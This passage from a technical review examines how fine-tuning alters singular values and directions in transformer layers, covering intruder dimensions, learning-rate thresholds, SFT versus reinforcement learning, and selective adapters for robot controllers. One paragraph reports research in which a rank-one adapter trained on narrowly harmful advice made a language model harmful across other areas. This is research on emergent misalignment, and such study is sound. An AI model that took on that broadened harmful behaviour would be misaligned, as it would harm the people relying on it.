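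He and Cao also ran roughly half of the swap test. They kept the new singular vectors throughout the model but replaced the singular values with the old ones, multiplied by a constant. Accuracy was 85.6% on the school problems, about the same as before, but fell from 65.5% to 61.7% on a harder set. Singular values from a different model with the same architecture gave 0%. The relative strengths of the directions are therefore essential, but the model did not depend much on how post-training had changed them. This may be because post-training had multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor, which left their relative sizes almost unchanged.

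Yu, Wang and colleagues had tried roughly the opposite swap on another language model, combining new singular values with old singular vectors, and accuracy on the new task barely changed. Neither experiment settles the question for a layer re-trained on little data, because both altered language models that had been trained much more extensively. Neither Subel and colleagues nor Darman and colleagues report either swap for their re-trained layers. Anyone with the saved weights of a base network and an adapted network could run both swaps in a few minutes, because they require only predictions on stored data.

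## Transformers: singular values and single-layer updates

A transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part has query, key, value and output matrices, which let each word or image patch use information from the others. The feed-forward part has larger matrices, which process each position separately. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds a trainable correction to one of these frozen matrices, and the adapter's rank is the number of directions the correction can use.

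Most studies of singular values examine networks in which every layer changed. Yu and colleagues compared published models before and after full fine-tuning, Si and colleagues fully fine-tuned a language model, and Xie and Alanwar trained adapters throughout each network. Fewer studies update only one part of a transformer, such as its last two layers, a single adapter, or the vision part of a robot's controller.

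### Whether the strongest directions survive

When they paired singular vectors by position, Si and colleagues and Yu and colleagues got opposite results for the strongest directions.

| | Si and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | One language model with 8 billion weights | 18 language models, 14 vision models |
| New task | Common-sense questions | Relations between sentences, or ImageNet categories |
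| Largest singular values | Rose | Mostly unchanged |
| Strongest directions | Nearly at right angles to the old ones | Mostly preserved |
| Weaker directions | Closely aligned with the old ones | Less well aligned than the strongest |

The results of Yu and colleagues are easier to explain, because how far an update turns a singular direction depends on the gap between its singular value and the others. For example, if an update of 0.01 links two directions of a symmetric matrix, it turns them by about 0.6 degrees when their singular values differ by 1, but by about 32 degrees when they differ by 0.01. The largest singular values are usually further apart than the rest, so the strongest directions should turn least.

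In the model that Si and colleagues fine-tuned, the strongest directions seem to have turned most. A single intruder direction at the top can't explain this, because it would also have mismatched the later pairs, which were closely aligned. The strongest old directions may instead have changed places or mixed with each other.

Xie and Alanwar's results make this more likely. They fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of the Llama 3 model that Si and colleagues used, and found no intruder dimensions, meaning that the strongest new vectors all still resembled some old vector. If the same is true of Si and colleagues' model, its old directions are still there at other positions in the list. However, the two studies used different training data, and Si and colleagues don't give the learning rate of their full fine-tuning. Comparing all pairs among the top 30 vectors, instead of only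 those at the same position, would probably settle the question.

The size of the update explains most of the variation among the models that Yu and colleagues examined. In a few cases the update was about as strong as the old matrix, but the matrix kept its strongest direction because the update was in the same direction.

The singular values changed very little in most of these models. The relative spectral distance was below 0.002 in the last layer of two vision transformers. But in the last block of a convolutional network pretrained on captioned images, it was 0.77 for one matrix and 1.02 for another, so the changes were about as large as the original singular values. Yu and colleagues attribute such changes to the large shift from captions to ImageNet categories. That can't be the whole explanation, because a larger network also pretrained on captioned images had distances of only 0.05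 and 0.06.

Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images with either true or shuffled labels. The directions turned much more with shuffled labels, which they take as evidence that stability depends on a meaningful relation between the old task and the new one. But memorising shuffled labels probably requires a larger update, and they themselves identify update size as the main cause of rotation. Comparing the two cases at equal update norm would separate these explanations.

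### The intruder threshold and the learning rate

Xie and Alanwar's law predicts how strong an update must be to create one of the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues linked to forgetting after LoRA. For a square matrix and an update in a random direction, the law is

(1/p) · sum of z / (z² − σᵢ²) = 1/θ

where σᵢ are the p singular values of the old matrix, θ is the strength of the update, and z is the new singular value that it creates. Rectangular matrices need a slightly longer formula. The threshold is the θ for which z lies just above the largest old singular value.

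For a matrix with 1,000 singular values, one equal to 2 and the rest equal to 1, the left-hand side at z = 2.02 is 0.68, so the threshold is 1/0.68 = 1.47. An adapter with a strength of 1 in its strongest direction would not create an intruder, but the same adapter multiplied by 1.5 would. The threshold is below 2 because the old matrix already stretches a random direction by about 1, and the update adds to that.

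One has to choose how far above the largest singular value to place z. In a typical layer of most of the models tested, moving z from 0.01% to 3% above that value changes the threshold by more than a factor of two.

Xie and Alanwar tested the law by multiplying trained adapters by a range of factors and recording when the first intruder appeared. The prediction was within a factor of two of the measured threshold in 82% of cases. Using each adapter's median measured threshold for all its layers would have done slightly better, at 83%. A simpler rule, which uses the largest old singular value as the threshold, achieved only 71% but ranked the layers slightly better. The law's advantage is that it gives roughly the right scale without any measured thresholds.

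Real intruders usually appeared at lower strengths than predicted, typically by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5. This is partly because an adapter contains several directions, and any of them can cross the threshold first.

Artificial updates provide stronger evidence for the mechanism. Xie and Alanwar added updates of equal norm to about 24 matrices of a Qwen language model. Updates concentrated in one random direction created intruders in every matrix, at almost exactly the predicted strength. Updates along the strongest old directions created none at any strength. Updates spread over 16 random directions had to be three times as strong as the concentrated ones to create intruders. Full fine-tuning spreads its update over about 350 to 400 directions.

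The learning rate can determine whether a network seems to keep its old directions. Xie and Alanwar trained the same adapter on the Mistral 7B language model at two learning rates.

| | Original learning rate | Half the learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers past the intruder threshold | 91% | 27% |
| Rise in perplexity on general text | 4.71 | 1.12 |
| Accuracy on school maths problems (the new task) | 64.6% | 68.8% |
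| Accuracy on everyday reasoning (62.6% before training) | 53.4% | 59.0% |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the rise measures forgetting. Halving the learning rate removed about three quarters of the rise without harming performance on the new task. The same change made little difference to a Qwen model, whose adapter was already below the threshold in most layers.

The threshold can therefore show which models need a weaker update, but the differences between layers have been less useful. Limiting each layer of the Mistral adapter according to its own threshold reduced forgetting by 62%. Weakening the update equally in all layers worked about as well, and halving the learning rate worked better.

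### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of fine-tuning all the weights of a language model. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy example solutions, while reinforcement learning rewards the model when its own answers are correct. The task was a card game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the out-of-distribution test.

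| Success under the new card values | Llama, 11 billion weights | Qwen, 7 billion weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best point during supervised fine-tuning | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| End of supervised fine-tuning | 9.0% | 17.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.4% | 19.7% |

Reinforcement learning recovered about three quarters of what the Llama model had lost. The evidence for Qwen is weaker. The published percentages fit a test of 234 hands. If so, Qwen lost and regained only six hands, which could easily be chance. The paper is also a draft that still contains the researchers' notes to each other.

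Both kinds of training left the singular values almost unchanged but rotated the singular vectors. Jin and colleagues report angles of 25 to 30 degrees for the strongest directions, rising towards 90 degrees for the weakest, with nearly the same curve for both methods. But they define these as the principal angles between two spaces, which are listed in increasing order. The curve would therefore rise whichever directions had rotated most, so it doesn't show that the strongest ones were more stable.

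Next, they restored the model's old singular vectors after supervised fine-tuning but kept the new singular values. Restoring the strongest 20% of directions, or all directions in the first quarter of the layers, recovered 70% to 80% of the performance under the new card values. Restoring the middle layers did the most damage to performance under the card values used in training.

Jin and colleagues conclude that directions matter far more than singular values. However, fine-tuning had barely changed the singular values, so combining the new ones with the old directions gives almost the old matrix and mostly undoes fine-tuning in the chosen layers. The experiment is better evidence of where the new skill is stored, apparently in the middle layers, than of whether directions matter more than singular values in general.

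They also suggest that singular vectors rotate because rotation can leave the predictions unchanged. In an attention head, no nonlinear function separates the value matrix from the output matrix, so one can rotate the outputs of the first and undo the rotation in the second. This changes the singular vectors but not the singular values or the predictions, so a rotation doesn't always mean that the model has learned something. But the possibility of such rotations doesn't explain why fine-tuning rotates the vectors, because the gradient has no component along a change that leaves the loss the same. Freezing one of the two matrices prevents these compensating rotations, just as freezing the neighbouring layers makes kernel amplitudes comparable in a convolutional network.

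### Why a Fourier transform means little for a dense matrix

A convolutional kernel's Fourier transform describes real spatial scales, but the order of the weights in a dense matrix only reflects how the neurons are numbered. This numbering is arbitrary, because one can reorder the rows of one matrix and the columns of the next in the same way without changing any prediction.

For example, suppose a neuron has the weights [1, 1, 0, 0]. Their Fourier transform has a magnitude of 1.4 at wavenumber 1 and zero at wavenumber 2. Renumbering the inputs so that the middle two swap places changes the weights to [1, 0, 1, 0], and the magnitudes become zero at wavenumber 1 and 2 at wavenumber 2. The neuron still computes the same output, but its spectrum is different. The singular values of a weight matrix don't depend on how the inputs are numbered.

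*VeFA* points out that renumbering can change the cosines between old and new singular vectors. This matters when comparing networks trained separately, but much less when comparing a network before and after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning adjusts the weights gradually from their old values.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *S2FT*, calculated the Fourier spectra of the updates that full fine-tuning made to a vision transformer. The spectra were nearly flat, and reproducing an update with an error below 10% required more than 90% of its Fourier coefficients. One would expect a flat spectrum if the numbering of the neurons carried no information.

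Zhang and colleagues then reordered the rows and columns to put similar ones next to each other, which concentrated the spectrum at low wavenumbers. They estimated the order from gradients on a small part of the training data. Training 3,000 Fourier coefficients per matrix in the new order gave an average accuracy of 73.6% over 19 image tasks, compared with 72.8% for an earlier method that trained 6,000 coefficients in the original order. The low wavenumbers help compress the update, but they don't correspond to large scales in the images, because the concentration comes from the sorting.

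Si and colleagues propose an adaptation method meant to adjust the strongest singular directions of a frozen matrix, in addition to an ordinary low-rank correction. To save computation, the method instead rescales the weights in the first 32 or 200 rows and columns. Because the numbering is arbitrary, that block has no special connection to the strongest directions, so the method's good results are not evidence that adjusting those directions is important. Cadenhead and colleagues deliberately restrict an adapter to the first few columns of a matrix and find that it remains competitive with adapters of similar size.

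### Updating only the last layers or one adapter

Yu and colleagues tested how much a language model can learn if its singular vectors stay fixed. They trained only the coefficients that rescale and combine the 300 strongest directions, and only in the last two layers. This left 0.36 million trainable parameters, or 0.2% of the model.

| | Trainable weights | Average score on eight language tasks |
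| --- | --- | --- |
| Biases only | 0.1 million | 86.2 |
| Coefficients in the last two layers | 0.36 million | 86.7 |
| LoRA | 1.33 million | 88.5 to 88.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 184 million | 88.3 |

The restricted method came within 1.6 points of full fine-tuning, so the old directions were enough for most of what these tasks required. It did worse than full fine-tuning on seven of the eight tasks. It did better on the task with the least training data (about 2,500 examples), where freezing should help most, but only by 0.4 points, or about one test example.

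When Yu and colleagues trained only a fixed share of the layers, they got better results from the deeper ones, whereas the shallow layers were better in the turbulence study. This difference makes sense if the best layer to train depends on where the shift occurs, because the language tasks require new kinds of answers about fairly ordinary text.

Training coefficients for the strongest, middle or weakest directions gave nearly the same results. This is surprising because removing the strongest directions from a model harmed it immediately, while removing the weakest 90% had almost no effect. A model may therefore be able to adapt through directions other than the ones it depends on most.

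Even one very small adapter can have broad effects. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues trained a single rank-one adapter on narrowly harmful advice, and the language model became harmful in other areas too. For an input x, a rank-one adapter adds

b · (a·x)

to the output of its matrix, where a and b are the two trained vectors. It can only push the output along one fixed direction b, and a·x determines how far. If a·x is large for many kinds of input, training on a narrow topic can change the model's behaviour on others. For a given norm, a rank-one update also has the greatest possible strength in one direction, so by Xie and Alanwar's law it is the kind most likely to create an intruder.

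This result shows that a small update can change a model's behaviour widely, but not that it can close a generalisation gap. The adapter had to strengthen a general tendency, whereas adapting to a new physical system may require many separate corrections.

### Finding the right part of a robot's controller

A vision-language-action model controls a robot from camera pictures and a written instruction. It usually has a vision encoder, a language model and an action head that outputs movements. In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026) used five such models, with 93 million to 7 billion weights, to test which of these parts need re-training after different shifts.

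They first re-trained one region at a time on a small number of demonstrations, froze the others, and measured the relative weight change. The region that changed most depended on the shift:

- After a change in colours, contrast or noise, it was the vision encoder.
- After rewording of the instructions, it was the language model.
- After the introduction of new objects, it was the vision encoder together with the action head.

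The same regions ranked highest in all five models and in two sets of simulated tasks. This agrees well with Lee and colleagues' finding that re-training image classifiers worked best in the layers close to the shift.

A large weight change doesn't prove that a region needed to change, because a region with many weights may compensate for errors elsewhere. Syed and colleagues therefore also compared each region's weight change with how much re-training that region improved the robot's success. The two rankings mostly agreed, with a median correlation of 0.87.

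They then applied all the shifts at once and adapted each model with 20 demonstrations per task. The table gives the results for the largest model. The four partial methods each trained about 16 million weights.

| | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 23.4% |
| Adapters of random size in each region | 42.8% |
| Adapters only in the most affected region | 56.1% |
| Adapters of the same rank everywhere | 62.4% |
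| Adapters sized by each region's estimated need | 73.4% |
| Full fine-tuning | 74.6% |

Training only the most affected region closed 64% of the gap to full fine-tuning, and distributing the weights according to need closed 98%. A combination of shifts is the hardest case for re-training one region, since each shift affects a different part of the model. Syed and colleagues don't report success rates for adapting only the vision encoder after a change in appearance alone, which would be a fairer test.

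An experiment with a real robot arm comes closer to such a test. After the researchers reworded the instructions, their method placed nearly all the trainable adapter weights in the later layers of the language model. These adapters had 3.1 million weights, 0.04% of the model, and raised the number of successes from 5 to 21 out of 30. Full fine-tuning raised it to 22. Adapters of about the same total size as the first set, but spread over the whole network, raised it only to 7.

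The adapted robots also faced new scenes without further training. After the change in appearance, the selective adapters succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts and full fine-tuning in 9. All methods trained for the same ten epochs, so full fine-tuning might have done better if it had stopped earlier. The selective adapters also beat the best other adapter method in all five kinds of new scene, but by at most six successes, and no single difference was statistically significant.

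Syed and colleagues estimate each region's need before any re-training, using ten unlabelled observations from the new setting. They measure how much the region's activations differ from those in the original setting, weighted by how strongly its weights affect the output. When the activations differ so much that the comparison becomes unreliable, they rely more on the size of the gradients. The estimated order of the regions had a median correlation of 0.91 with the order found by re-training. A high correlation is easier to reach by chance in any one case when a model has only three to six regions, but it held across many combinations of model and shift.

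This estimate comes closer than the turbulence study's loss landscapes to choosing layers in advance, because Syed and colleagues compared it with re-training results for every region. It helped less when no single region stood out, as when objects partly hid the robot's target. In that test, the selective adapters succeeded 16 times out of 30, compared with 19 for another adapter method. The estimate also can't detect when the same picture and instruction now require a different movement, because it relies on unlabelled observations.
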